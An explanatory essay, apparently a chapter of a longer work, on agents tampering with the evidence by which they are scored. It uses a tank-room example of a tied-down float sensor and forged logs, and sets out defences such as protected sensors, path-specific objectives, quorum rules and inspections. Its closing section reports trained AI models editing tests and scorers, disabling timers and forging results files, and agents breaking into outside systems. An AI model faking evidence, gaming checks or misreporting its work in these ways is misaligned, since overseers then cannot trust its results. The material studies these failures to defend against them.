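The calculation that left the agent's belief at 0.6 is one case of a general rule. Suppose the floor will be dry with probability $p$, given the precautions the agent has taken. After a reading $s$, the agent's belief that it is dry becomes $p_s$. Since $P(s)\,p_s$ is the probability that the agent gets reading $s$ and the floor is dry, adding this up over all possible readings gives

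$$\sum_s P(s)\, p_s = p$$

The average belief after looking at the evidence thus equals the belief beforehand. With a working float and no precautions, the agent has a 0.6 chance of ending up certain that the floor is dry and a 0.4 chance of ending up certain that it is wet, so its average belief that the floor is dry is 0.6. With a tied-down float, its belief always stays at 0.6. Changing the sensor cannot move this average, but careful work raises it to 0.95 by raising $p$.

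Suppose the designer drops the threshold and gives the agent 10 points multiplied by its belief. Although the reward depends only on a belief, each option then has exactly the same average reward as it would if someone scored the real state of the floor, so careful work is the best option. Hibbard's formula, applied to the tank room, rewards the agent in this way. The objection to the epistemic fix therefore largely disappears for an agent that reasons correctly, remembers what it did and has an accurate model.

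### What a threshold still allows

A pass mark brings back some reason to interfere with the sensor, because the rule fixes only the average belief and the agent can choose how beliefs spread around it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses this kind of choice. In its main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge starts with a 0.3 probability of guilt and convicts if it reaches 0.5. With a perfectly informative investigation, she convicts 30% of the time. But the prosecutor can instead commission one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three out of seven innocent ones. That result raises the judge's probability to exactly 0.5, so she convicts 60% of the time, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why.

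The tank-room agent can do something similar with a slack string. Suppose the string never affects a reading when the floor is dry but holds the ball down in one sixth of spills. Without precautions, the probability of a "down" reading is then

$$0.6 + 0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{6} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

and the belief after such a reading is $0.6 / \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.9$, which is just enough to pass. The agent knows about the string and has reasoned correctly, but it now passes two thirds of the time instead of 60%. In one pass out of ten, the floor is wet.

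The agent can't gain more than this from the float. If every pass requires a belief of at least $\tau$, and beliefs must average $p$, the probability of passing cannot exceed $p/\tau$. At a threshold of 0.9, interference can increase the chance of passing by at most a ninth. At 0.99, the limit is about 1%. Here the slack string raises the value of doing nothing from 6 to about 6.7, before subtracting the effort of fitting it, so careful work is still better at 7.5. The limit helps most with the tasks that were previously most exposed. An agent with the impossible job could once earn nearly the full value of the goal by faking, but if $p$ is 0, $p/\tau$ is also 0, so faking earns it nothing.

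A threshold can also tempt a careful agent to stay ignorant. After careful work, the agent is already 95% sure that the floor will stay dry. That is above the threshold, so a working sensor can only make it fail. If it also unplugs the sensor, it passes every time and scores $10 - 2 - 1 = 7$. This is half a point less than it would score with the sensor on, so an agent that could unplug it for less than half a point of effort would do so. The floor would be just as dry, but nobody would find out about the spills, which happen in one shift in twenty. A designer can prevent this by setting the threshold above 0.95.

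Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that full disclosure is best for the sender if its payoff is a convex (upward-curving) function of the receiver's belief. If the tank-room designer awards 10 times the *square* of the belief, an agent that takes no precautions can expect 6 points with a working float but only 3.6 with an unplugged one. Such an agent has a reason to keep the float working, whereas one rewarded in proportion to its belief is indifferent apart from the effort involved.

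These results assume that the receiver sees how the sender set up the test and that the sender can't distort or conceal the result. The sender and receiver are separate people, a prosecutor and a judge, but a footnote points out a strong connection with research on people who have preferences over their own beliefs and choose what information to get. The tank-room agent is in that position when its score depends on its own belief. It is both sender and receiver, so the assumption that the receiver sees how the test was set up becomes the assumption that the agent remembers the string.

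### Riggable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, use a similar rule about averages to study agents that learn their reward function while already acting on it. They call a learning process *unriggable* if the expected reward function is the same whatever the agent does, and *riggable* otherwise. A stronger condition, *uninfluenceable*, requires that facts about the environment determine the reward function, so the agent can only find out what it is.

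In their running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is easier, so it is worth 10 points to the child, while success as a doctor is worth 1. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. But it is still influenceable, because the choice of parent decides the goal whenever the two would disagree.

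An evaluator that reads the log without accounting for the string is riggable in much the same way. Tying down the ball raises the evaluator's average belief in a dry floor from 0.6 to 1 without changing the floor. If the evaluator accounts for the string, the average stays at 0.6. The comparison needs one adjustment, because the manager *wants* the agent to raise that average by taking care. She needs a process whose average doesn't change when the agent interferes only with the sensor.

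In Armstrong and colleagues' simulations, an agent with a riggable learning process behaved much like one with an absence goal. The agent moved around a small grid containing both parents, some money and a stethoscope. In one version, the agent could predict that both parents would say "doctor", but the learning process counted only answers it had received. The agent therefore avoided both parents, which left the two careers equally weighted, and went for the money. This scored 4.9 by the agent's own accounting but −0.1 under the correct reward function, while an agent that acted on the predictable answer scored 0.9. In another version, the agent could already predict that the mother would say "banker", but it walked over to get her answer on record before collecting the money, which reduced its score from 9.9 to 9.5.

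Holding the average fixed isn't enough to prevent manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess, where a coin toss decides which side it plays and it is supposed to be rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the reward so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each of the two reward functions still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Something similar could happen in a tank room where half of all shifts have a spill. If the agent rewired the float to signal "up" on a dry floor and "down" on a wet one, the proportion of "down" readings would stay the same while every reading was wrong. An evaluator that checked only the long-run averages would not detect the change, although one that knew about the rewiring could reverse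 the readings.

Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the goal on what would have happened without the agent's interference. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write the reward itself. If the instruction refers instead to what *would have been* written had nobody switched the agent on, the agent learns nothing about the answer by writing in the envelope. In the tank room, the designer could score the agent on what the float would have shown if the agent hadn't touched it. Tying down the ball would then be useless, but someone would still have to work out what the disabled float would have shown.

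### When the evaluator does not know about the string

Belief-based scoring works only while the agent's calculation includes the string. There are several ways the string can be left out, and one is that the agent forgets tying it. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, point out that theoretical models usually give an agent a perfect record of its past, whereas a real agent's memory is part of the environment, so the environment can change it. In Everitt and colleagues' diagrams, each belief state follows from the previous one and the latest action and observation, and the agent has no separate way to delete what it knows.

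Whether the agent would want to erase its memory depends on when and how the designer computes the score. If the agent judges a plan by running its present model through every step, including tying the string and deleting the record, the predicted belief stays at 0.6 throughout, because that model loses no information. But if the score depends on what is in memory at the end of the shift, faking gains 8 points minus the effort of erasing the record, as it did under sensor-relative belief. Hibbard proves that an agent won't rewrite its own utility function if it makes only changes that strictly improve its expected utility, but he assumes that the environment can't read or write the agent's program. An agent with an editable memory comes close to violating that assumption.

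If the evaluator is a manager who reads only the log, her calculation also leaves out the string. She might allow for the possibility of faking, as the judge allows for the prosecutor's motives, but she can't see how this agent has set up its sensor. Suppose she believes that the agent works carefully on some shifts and fakes the readings on the rest. With the numbers used here, a log full of dry readings leaves her at least 90% sure that the floor was dry, as long as she thinks the agent fakes no more than about 24% of shifts. The agent can then fake every shift and pass. If she thinks it fakes more than that, no log will satisfy her, and the agent gets no reward even when it works carefully.

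The agent's own model may also never have represented the tampering. Hibbard's first agent learned about its delusion box by trying it out during a training period. By switching the box on and then off again, it could see that the cycle had usually advanced by the expected number of steps in the meantime, which showed that something behind its observations had kept going. An agent trained only with untouched floats would have no such experience.

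The result depends on what the model lacks. If it doesn't connect the string with the float at all, the agent has no reason to tie the ball down, although it will draw the wrong conclusion if something snags the float by accident. A partly correct model is worse, because it might correctly predict that tying the ball down produces "down" readings and still treat every "down" reading as a sign of a dry floor. An agent with this model has a reason to use the string, will believe the floor is dry, and scores 8 by faking the reading. Training a model to predict readings could easily produce this mistake, since a model can predict them perfectly without distinguishing the position of the ball from the state of the floor.

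## Extra conditions on the evidence, and protected sensors and records

A designer who doubts that the agent's model connects the string with the readings can add conditions to the goal. The agent must still end the shift knowing that there was no spill, but only some ways of learning this count. Researchers who built planners for computer systems needed similar conditions in the early 1990s, for reasons unrelated to cheating.

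### Goals that limit how an agent may find out

*Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, 1994) describes Rodney, an early version of the softbot that XII later controlled. Rodney's goals used UWL, a planning language that Etzioni, Hanks and colleagues introduced in *An Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information* (1992). UWL separates effects that change the world from effects that only change what the planner knows. Either kind of effect can achieve an ordinary `satisfy` goal.

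That freedom causes problems when the goal is to find something. Suppose a user wants Rodney to find the file named `core-dump`. If Rodney may use any means, it can rename `paper.tex` to `core-dump`. It then knows which file has that name, but if the user then deletes `core-dump`, the paper is lost. Etzioni and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to change the world so that another object fits a description meant to pick out a particular one.

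UWL therefore has a `find-out` goal, which roughly requires Rodney to determine that something is true without changing it. It also has a `hands-off` condition, which forbids the plan from changing a given fact. For example, a user can add one to stop Rodney from deleting any files.

Some tasks require an agent to learn a fact and then change it, such as finding the file currently named `paper.tex` and renaming it `kr.tex`. Golden and Weld's *Representing Sensing Actions* (1996) introduced goals about the initial state for this purpose. Golden's *Leap Before You Look* (1998) explains that an `initially` goal requires the agent to know, by the end of its plan, whether the fact was true when it received the goal. The agent can change the fact after looking, but changing it first only obscures the initial value.

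If the manager uses such a goal at the end of a shift to ask whether the floor is wet, the agent has to look before it mops. But during the shift, a `find-out` goal would be wrong for "no spill" because it would forbid the agent from influencing whether there is a spill, and the agent's job is to prevent spills. The designer would have to use `satisfy` for keeping the floor dry and ask a separate question about what happened.

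None of these goals covers the sensor unless the designer names it. Renaming a file changes the fact in question, so the agent's resulting belief is true, whereas tying down the ball makes the agent's record false without changing the floor. The softbot's planners were not built to consider this possibility. Golden describes the agent's information as massively incomplete but correct, and Golden and colleagues make the same assumption for XII.

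A designer could add a `hands-off` condition for the ball's freedom to move. The planner would then reject any plan with an action described as changing that freedom. But every link in the evidence chain needs its own condition, and it is easy to miss one. For example, a rubber mat over the drain keeps liquid away from the float without touching it. The condition also forbids helpful changes, so an agent that found the ball stuck could not free it.

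Golden and Weld's language can express a looser condition, called a tidiness goal, that lets the agent change a fact as long as it restores the original value by the end. This is sensible for file permissions but would be nearly useless for a float, because the agent could tie the ball down in the morning and untie it in the evening.

### Requiring an intact sensor

The designer could require evidence that the float was working instead of listing forbidden changes. The goal would then be met only if the agent knows both that there was no spill and that the ball was free for the whole shift. Suppose a small switch on the float's hinge logs "free" or "stuck" every minute.

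Write $w_1$ for "the float was working" and $w_2$ for "the switch was working". After a shift of "down" and "free" entries, the evaluator has

$$K(w_1 \to no\ spill) \quad \text{and} \quad K(w_2 \to w_1), \quad \text{so} \quad K(w_2 \to no\ spill)$$

The assumption has moved from the float to the switch, and a camera pointed at the switch would move it to the camera. After $n$ checks the evaluator has $K(w_n \to no\ spill)$, where $w_n$ is the claim that the last device was working. No number of checks turns this into $K(no\ spill)$, because $w_n$ depends on its own chain of evidence. This integrity regress follows from sensor-relative belief, though the papers on planning and on faulty agents don't state it for an agent that wants to pass a test. Kuznets notes a related drawback of allowing for faulty agents in general, which is that the designer has to give up the usual assumption that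 every message received was sent. Here, that means a "free" entry in the log may not have come from the switch.

The agent could test the float instead of relying on a second sensor. Golden's planner, PUCCINI, can act on an assumption and verify it afterwards, which he calls leaping before you look. For example, it might try a combination on a safe to find out whether it works. Only an observation counts as verification, because making the assumption true later doesn't show that it was true when the planner relied on it. In the tank room, the agent could work from the readings all day and lift the ball in the evening to see whether it moves.

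But Golden adds that the planner must protect the assumption between the action that relies on it and the check. PUCCINI protects it by rejecting or reordering steps that would interfere. An agent that wants to pass has a reason to interfere, and can remove the string just before the test. To rule this out, the evaluator needs evidence about the hours between the action and the test.

The regress matters less to a designer who only wants to make tampering unattractive. An agent that fakes the result has to defeat every check, and each one lowers its payoff. With the base payoffs, faking the float takes away 2 points and leaves 8, while careful work yields 7.5. If wedging the switch takes away another point, faking leaves 7 and the agent works carefully. The evaluator still has no factive knowledge of a dry floor, but the floor is dry in 95% of shifts instead of 60%. But the extra check doesn't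 help if one piece of string can hold both the ball and the switch.

### Forbidding tampering

The manager might tell the agent not to tamper with anything. This is a new avoidance goal, with "tampering" in place of "spill", and it raises the same question of how to check it. If the goal counts as met when there is no record of tampering, the agent can tie down the ball and leave no record. If the goal requires knowledge that there was no tampering, the agent can benefit from faking evidence of that too.

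*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a reward *unenforceable* when the designer knows what to reward but may be unable to ensure that the reward is applied. In the paper's example, a designer can easily specify a penalty for modifying a reward function's physical implementation, but the modified version may no longer apply the penalty. A penalty for silencing the tank-room sensor has the same weakness if the program that applies it uses the log to detect the silence.

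A prohibition works better as a limit on what the agent will plan than as something an evaluator scores afterwards. A planner with a `hands-off` condition on the float doesn't need evidence that it left the float alone, because it discards plans that would disturb the float. This avoids the regress, but it depends on the planner's descriptions of its own actions, much as belief-based scoring depends on the agent's model. The designer must also be able to build the planner this way, and many agents instead learn their behaviour from rewards. If such an agent gets the same reward whether or not it ties down the ball, the reward gives it no reason to obey the prohibition.

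### Rewarding the whole history

Everitt and colleagues consider a reward function that reads everything the agent has done and observed, and not just its latest observation:

$$R_t = R(O_1, A_1, \ldots, O_t, A_t)$$

Such a function can detect whether the agent has followed a particular deterministic policy, a fixed rule that picks each action from the history so far. Their Claim 7 uses this to show that if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, then some history-based reward function avoids the problem of tampering with inputs. That function rewards the agent only as long as the agent's actions match the policy.

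In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the function would reward an agent that takes one step up, then steps to the right, then stops. An agent that detours to the square that adds fake diamonds has left the approved sequence, so it gets no reward, however many diamonds it sees.

Everitt and colleagues call this solution conceptually simple but perhaps impractical. A designer who knows the right policy well enough to reward only that policy could usually program the agent to follow it without rewards. Designers want a function that recognises when the task is complete and an agent that searches for efficient ways to complete it. This is harder to achieve if the agent can influence how its observations relate to the task.

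In the tank room, careful work might mean following a written procedure: open the valve a quarter of the way, check the level every minute, and close the valve at 90%. If the agent gets 10 points for following the procedure, it nets 8, and tying down the ball earns it nothing. But the manager now also rewards the 5% of careful shifts that end in a spill, and the agent has no reason to look for a better procedure. Careful work isn't fully reliable either, so the claim's condition holds only approximately.

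A compromise would be to reward a dry log unless the history includes tying down the ball. The designer then has to anticipate other ways of disabling a float, including ones made up of ordinary steps, such as cleaning it with something sticky.

This approach could still catch tampering that belief-based scoring misses. A belief state only summarises the history, so a history-based function can reward any task that a belief-based one can, as Everitt and colleagues point out. If the agent's model leaves out the string, the string may disappear from the belief state, but the history still includes the action of tying it.

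All this assumes the history is accurate. In the formal model, the reward function receives the agent's actions directly. A real plant needs an action log, which the agent may be able to falsify. History-based rewards also don't generally prevent an agent from replacing the reward function, since the original can't penalize the agent once the replacement is running.

### Leaving the sensor out of the objective

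Farquhar and colleagues instead remove the agent's reason to influence the sensor. They divide the state into a robust part, $S$, which the agent may use freely, and a *delicate* part, $Z$. A state is delicate if a suitable reward for it is hard to specify and deliberate action can easily make it worse. Their examples include people's political beliefs and the implementation of a reward function. In the tank room, the condition of the float would qualify, because a reward for keeping it intact is hard to enforce.

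The agent then maximises only the part of its effect on the reward that doesn't pass through $Z$. To score a possible action $a$, the designer picks a default action $\bar a$, works out what the delicate state would have been under the default, and calculates the reward as though the delicate state had those values. Apart from a constant, the path-specific objective is

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, \mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\, a}$$

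where $\pi$ is the policy that the agent expects to follow later and $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ is the delicate state under the default action. Proposition 1 states that an agent trained this way has no instrumental incentive to control $Z$. The proof removes the arrows from the agent's actions to $Z$, and from $S$ to $Z$, in the causal influence diagram. No directed path from action to reward through $Z$ is then left.

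Suppose the default in the tank room is to leave the float alone. A plan to tie down the ball is then scored as if the ball were free, so it gets $0.6 \times 10 - 2 = 4$. Careful work still scores 7.5. Scoring the plans by the real state of the floor would give the same results, because an untouched float is always right in this example.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent whose task is to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1. The short way would give 10, but a person standing beside a river is blocking it. A standard agent pushes the person into the river and gets 10. An agent with the path-specific objective scores the short way as though the person were still blocking it, so it takes the long way.

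But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent will take the short way. The researchers tested an agent that acts at random one time in ten. It sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then used the open path, which raised its average reward to 1.43. They say designers often want this responsiveness.

Suppose the ball gets stuck by accident, and the designer uses its current condition as the default. The agent then scores its plans on the assumption that the ball will stay stuck, so doing nothing is worth 10 and careful work is worth 8. It stops taking care, although it never touched the float, and the tank-room manager doesn't want that. A default in which the ball is always free would prevent this.

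Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to estimate what the delicate state would have been: simulating a trusted default policy, applying a rule for how the state normally changes, or holding the state at its current value. The estimate must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being scored, or the incentive comes back.

The method needs a causal model, and experiments alone usually can't supply a good enough one, because path-specific effects beyond a single time step aren't identifiable from experiments. The difficulty comes from variables that pass on the agent's influence along both permitted and excluded paths. A wet floor would be such a variable if the liquid lifted the ball and also gummed up its hinge. Further assumptions can solve the problem in a simulator, where the designer can rerun the same shift with a different float. In a real plant, someone also has to decide what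 counts as part of the float and what counts as the rest of the room.

Even with a perfect model, an agent with no incentive to control the float may still damage it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate state to be *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet.

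A simulation of content recommendation treated users' preferences as delicate. With all three estimates, preferences drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, without meaningful harm to accuracy. But users became more interested in whatever they saw, so their preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random. Likewise, if fast filling tends to jam the float, the tank-room agent may jam it without meaning to. The agent also has no incentive to repair the float, because its score is calculated as though its actions don't affect the float.

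### Counting sources that the agent cannot all corrupt

The regress can stop at evidence that the agent can't alter, or can't alter cheaply enough for tampering to be worthwhile. One way to get such evidence is to require several sources to agree. Suppose that at most $f$ sources are corrupt and that $f+1$ different sources report a claim $\varphi$. The argument that $\varphi$ is true takes three steps:

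1. If all $f+1$ of these sources were corrupt, there would be more than $f$ corrupt sources. So at least one of them, $j$, is correct.
2. A report from $j$ conveys only that if $j$ is correct, it believes $\varphi$. Since $j$ is correct, it does believe $\varphi$.
3. Whatever a correct source believes is true, so $\varphi$ is true.

The recipient doesn't have to know which source is $j$. With only $f$ agreeing sources the argument fails at the start, because all of them might be corrupt. Kuznets derives the rule formally, using the "hope" operator $H_i$ for what a message from a possibly faulty agent conveys. For any group $G$ of at least $f+1$ agents,

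$$\bigwedge_{i \in G} H_i\varphi \to \varphi$$

The ordinary logic of knowledge cannot express counting, which had made it hard to explain how agents learn anything from sources that might lie. Kuznets avoids this problem by writing the limit of at most $f$ corrupt agents out of $n$ as a long "or" statement, which is true if at least one group of $n-f$ agents consists entirely of correct ones.

An honest agent also needs enough sources to pass. If $f$ of them may lie or stay silent, the other $n-f$ must supply $f+1$ reports, so $n$ must be at least $2f+1$. To tolerate one bad float, the plant needs three floats and a rule that accepts any two "down" readings.

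If every possible world has at most one corrupt float, "down" readings from two floats are enough for the evaluator to have factive knowledge that there was no spill, while a reading from one float is not. But this limit is an assumption about the agent as well as the floats. Accidents may rarely affect two floats at once, but an agent can tie down any number of them.

The payoffs can supply a reason for the limit. If faking each float requires its own piece of string, and each piece deducts 2 points, faking two floats deducts 4 and leaves a payoff of 6. Careful work yields 7.5, so an agent that compares payoffs leaves the floats alone. A harder job requires more floats. Suppose care still deducts 2 points but keeps the floor dry only 60% of the time, and the floor stays dry only 20% of the time without it. The best honest payoff is then 4. Faking three floats also yields 4, so the rule must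 require four matching readings to make honesty strictly better.

These figures assume that the agent has to corrupt each source separately. If both floats report to the same log and the agent can alter the log for 2 points, faking scores 8 again. The agent will take the route that uses the fewest points, so adding floats doesn't help once the log is easier to attack. Under the $f+1$ rule, floats that share a log count as one source if the agent can edit it. Floats can also share a weakness because of where they are placed. Three floats in one drain all stay down if the agent covers the drain with a mat.

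### What protected records establish

Protecting the log can make that route more expensive. One standard method uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Finding a different text with the same fingerprint is infeasible in practice. Each log entry is stored with a fingerprint computed from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

$$h_t = H(h_{t-1},\, entry_t)$$

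If the agent changes the 10 o'clock entry from "float up" to "float down", that entry's fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An agent with full control of the log could recompute them all, so the manager needs to keep a copy of a recent fingerprint somewhere the agent can't reach, such as on her phone. She can then detect a change to any entry up to that point in the log, but not to later ones.

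A log like this is tamper-evident, which means the agent can still delete it, but the manager will then know that records are missing. If the goal requires a full set of readings, the shift will count as a failure.

Digital signatures protect readings on their way to the log. Each float contains a secret key and uses it to sign every reading. Anyone with the matching public key can check that a device holding the secret key signed the reading and that nobody has changed it since. The signed message should include the time or a serial number, because otherwise the agent could resubmit yesterday's dry readings. If the agent can obtain the secret key, it can also sign false readings.

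Neither method shows that a reading was true when the float produced it. A tied-down float signs "down" 480 times in a shift while the floor is wet, and a tamper-evident log preserves all 480 entries exactly as the float sent them. If signing and fingerprints raise the deduction for altering the shared log from 2 points to 5, the smallest deduction is again the 4 points for tying down both floats, and faking again earns 6. The protection works, but only because the second float also raised the deduction for tampering at the first link.

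Protecting against accidents is also different from protecting against an agent with a motive. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of making a user type out a command to delete a repository. This makes accidental deletion unlikely but doesn't stop someone who wants to delete it, whereas a secret password helps with both. A plastic cover would keep the tank-room agent from knocking the float while cleaning, but an agent with a use for the string could lift the cover off.

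Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. In the tank room, a defence could fail without any change to the equipment. If the agent learns to tie down each float at a loss of 1 point instead of 2, it loses 2 points for two floats and scores 8 by faking. Everitt and colleagues prefer designs that leave the agent with no instrumental goal to tamper. But those designs depend on an accurate model or a correct causal diagram, and a lock can still help if the model or diagram is wrong.

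### How often an outside check must succeed

An outside check, such as a visit from an inspector, can make up for evidence that is cheap to fake. Suppose it finds tampering with probability $d$ and cancels the reward when it does. If $h$ is the best honest payoff, honesty is better than faking when

$$d > \frac{V - f - h}{V}$$

where $f$ is again the cost of faking, not the number of corrupt sources. With the base payoffs this gives the same 5% as before. For the harder job, where care succeeds 60% of the time and doing nothing 20%, it gives $(10 - 2 - 4)/10$, or 40%. A check that is more than adequate for the usual job could be far too weak for this one, even though the string and the inspector are the same.

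| Job | Best honest payoff | Detection needed with one float | Detection needed with two separate floats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care works 95% of the time, doing nothing 60% | 7.5 | above 5% | none |
| Care works 60% of the time, doing nothing 20% | 4 | above 40% | above 20% |
| Nothing the agent does can keep the floor dry | 0 | above 80% | above 60% |

For the impossible job, the check can't produce a dry floor. The most it can do is make the agent stop claiming one.

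A harsher penalty lowers the required detection rate. If the agent also loses 10 points when the inspector catches it, the denominator becomes 20, and the harder job with one float needs detection above 20%. But false alarms raise the required rate, because they take rewards away from honest agents. If the inspector wrongly cancels one in ten of the passes that an agent earns by careful work, detection in the base case must exceed 14.5% instead of 5%.

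On the harder job, where the floor is wet in 80% of shifts worked without care, an inspector who looks only at the floor would have to visit more than half of all shifts to reach a 40% chance of catching the agent. Her visits must also be unpredictable. An agent that knows which shifts she will visit can work carefully on those and tie down the ball on the others, where it has no chance of getting caught. And if she gives the agent enough notice to mop, she will find a dry floor whenever she visits.

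## Evidence tampering seen in trained AI agents

The tank-room agent compares payoffs by definition, but we can only learn whether trained agents behave similarly by observing them. Most observations so far come from language models that write and run code. A model typically gets a task, some files and a test, which is a program that runs the model's code and checks the results. The test serves the same purpose as the float, log and goal test in the tank room.

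Researchers usually count "reward hacking" or "cheating", and both terms cover much more than evidence tampering. The table sorts the common behaviours.

| What the model does | Tank-room equivalent | Alters the evidence chain? |
|---|---|---|
| finds hidden answers and copies them | reads the inspector's timetable | no |
| writes code that works only on the cases in the test | keeps the floor dry only around the drain | no |
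| rewrites the test or the scoring program | adds a rule that gives `-spill` after any shift | yes, at the rule or goal test |
| fills in a results file without doing the work | types dry readings into the log | yes, at the log |
| falsely tells a person that it followed the rules | tells the manager it never touched the float | yes, if she relies on its report |

An ordinary wrong answer doesn't count as tampering, because the test result is still accurate. The reward hacking in *BAITBENCH* doesn't count either, because the agents could read the scoring program but not change it. They exploited flaws in the data, such as near-copies of test examples in the training set. Their high scores on the public test were real, but didn't carry over to new data.

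The same goes for the examples of cheating that METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives from its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model didn't change the tests in either case. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Counting cheating attempts as failures gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The estimates show how badly cheating can disrupt a measurement, but they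 give little indication of how often GPT-5.6 Sol falsifies evidence.

### Editing the test or the scorer

Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game, at first by agreeing with a user's political opinions and later by editing a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. The researchers then gave it access to the code that computed its own reward, which it had never been trained to edit. It edited the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and in 7 of those it also changed tests that might have exposed the edit. A comparison model that hadn't been through the series made no such edit in 100,000 trials. Retraining the model not to game the early tasks made tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

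That training rewarded gaming by design. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that learned reward hacking in coding environments closer to those of ordinary training. According to *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), they found that the hacking could generalise to deception and sabotage-like behaviour in some evaluations, and that certain countermeasures reduced these effects.

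Commercial models have also altered scorers outside such experiments. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives three cases from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. When o3 was asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip, it wrote code that found and returned the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed. The code also disabled the command that made the timer wait for the chip to finish, so the program seemed to run almost instantly. Copying the answer left the evidence alone, but disabling the command corrupted a measurement, much as the string does to the float. In another task, o3 redefined "equals" so that the scorer's comparison always came out true. In a third, it replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success.

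METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of an early o3 version's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks it eventually occurred in every run. METR suggests that the rate was higher on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass, and perhaps also because the tasks are harder. Either explanation would fit the idea that agents tamper when it is easier than doing the task, but this comparison can't separate them, and the model also ran with different supporting software on the two sets of tasks.

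Those rates mix edited scorers with other hacks. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, counted edits to the scoring program separately. They built agents on two open models, TinyLlama and a version of Qwen, and asked them to improve a machine-learning system whose scoring program was among the files they could edit. With nothing protected, agents tried to change the scoring in half of 240 episodes for each model. That rate may not hold for either of the two agent designs tested, because each set of 240 pools equal numbers of episodes from both. The rate would be one half if one design always edited the scorer and the other never did. Any edit to the scoring file also counted as an attempt, whatever its purpose, although the scores that agents reported did tend to exceed the true ones.

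*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests for existing coding problems so that they contradict the written instructions. The researchers told models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant that a model had broken the instructions. They therefore didn't have to judge whether a pass was legitimate, as they would for a task with an honest solution. In the "one-off" version, the test has one wrong expected value, while the "conflicting" version requires two incompatible results.

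On 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. On 103 self-contained programming problems, it passed only three of the one-off versions (2.9%).

Only some of these passes involved tampering. Models edited the tests, redefined "equals", wrote code that recognised the test's inputs, or wrote code that counted calls so it could return different outputs for the same input. The last two methods leave the test intact, and its result accurately reflects what the code returned. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's models mostly wrote code that recognised the test's inputs, so most of GPT-5's 76% is probably outside the definition of evidence tampering. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which accounted for more than 79% of their passes on the conflicting tasks.

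A model can edit a test without falsifying it. In one case, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found an incorrect assertion in a test and reversed it. The edit broke an explicit instruction, but it also removed the error, which made the test better evidence. The rates therefore measure how often models change a test without permission, not how often they falsify one.

Zhong and colleagues also found more cheating on tasks that had been easier in their original form. This doesn't contradict the cost condition, which predicts more tampering on hard tasks, because no task in this set can be passed honestly. The tasks differ in how much work cheating takes, and a model may have to understand a complicated program before it can pass the program's tests by cheating.

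### Forging the record

Thaman tested 13 models on tasks that had honest solutions. One task was to prepare data, select features, split the data, train a system and evaluate it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that would check its submission and worked out that the program never loaded the trained system. It then wrote plausible accuracy figures into the results file and submitted an empty file in place of the system. The automated checks accepted the submission, but a separate recomputation on hidden data exposed it.

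In Thaman's benchmark, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each model attempted 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of up to seven tasks. Forged or skipped steps were the most common exploit in the chains, but the overall rates also include copied answers and other hacks that don't tamper with evidence. A rate of 0% is weak evidence that a model never uses exploits, because a model with a true rate of 3% would still have about a 10% chance of showing none in 75 independent runs.

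DeepSeek-V3, which starts from the same base model as R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6%. R1-Zero's later training was mostly reinforcement learning, while V3's relied mainly on examples to imitate. This suggests that training on rewards encourages exploits, although the two models' later training differed in other ways.

The most elaborate attempts to falsify records came in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of these agents had tasks that a flaw in the benchmark made impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the outside investigators, says that agents found a universal cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it.

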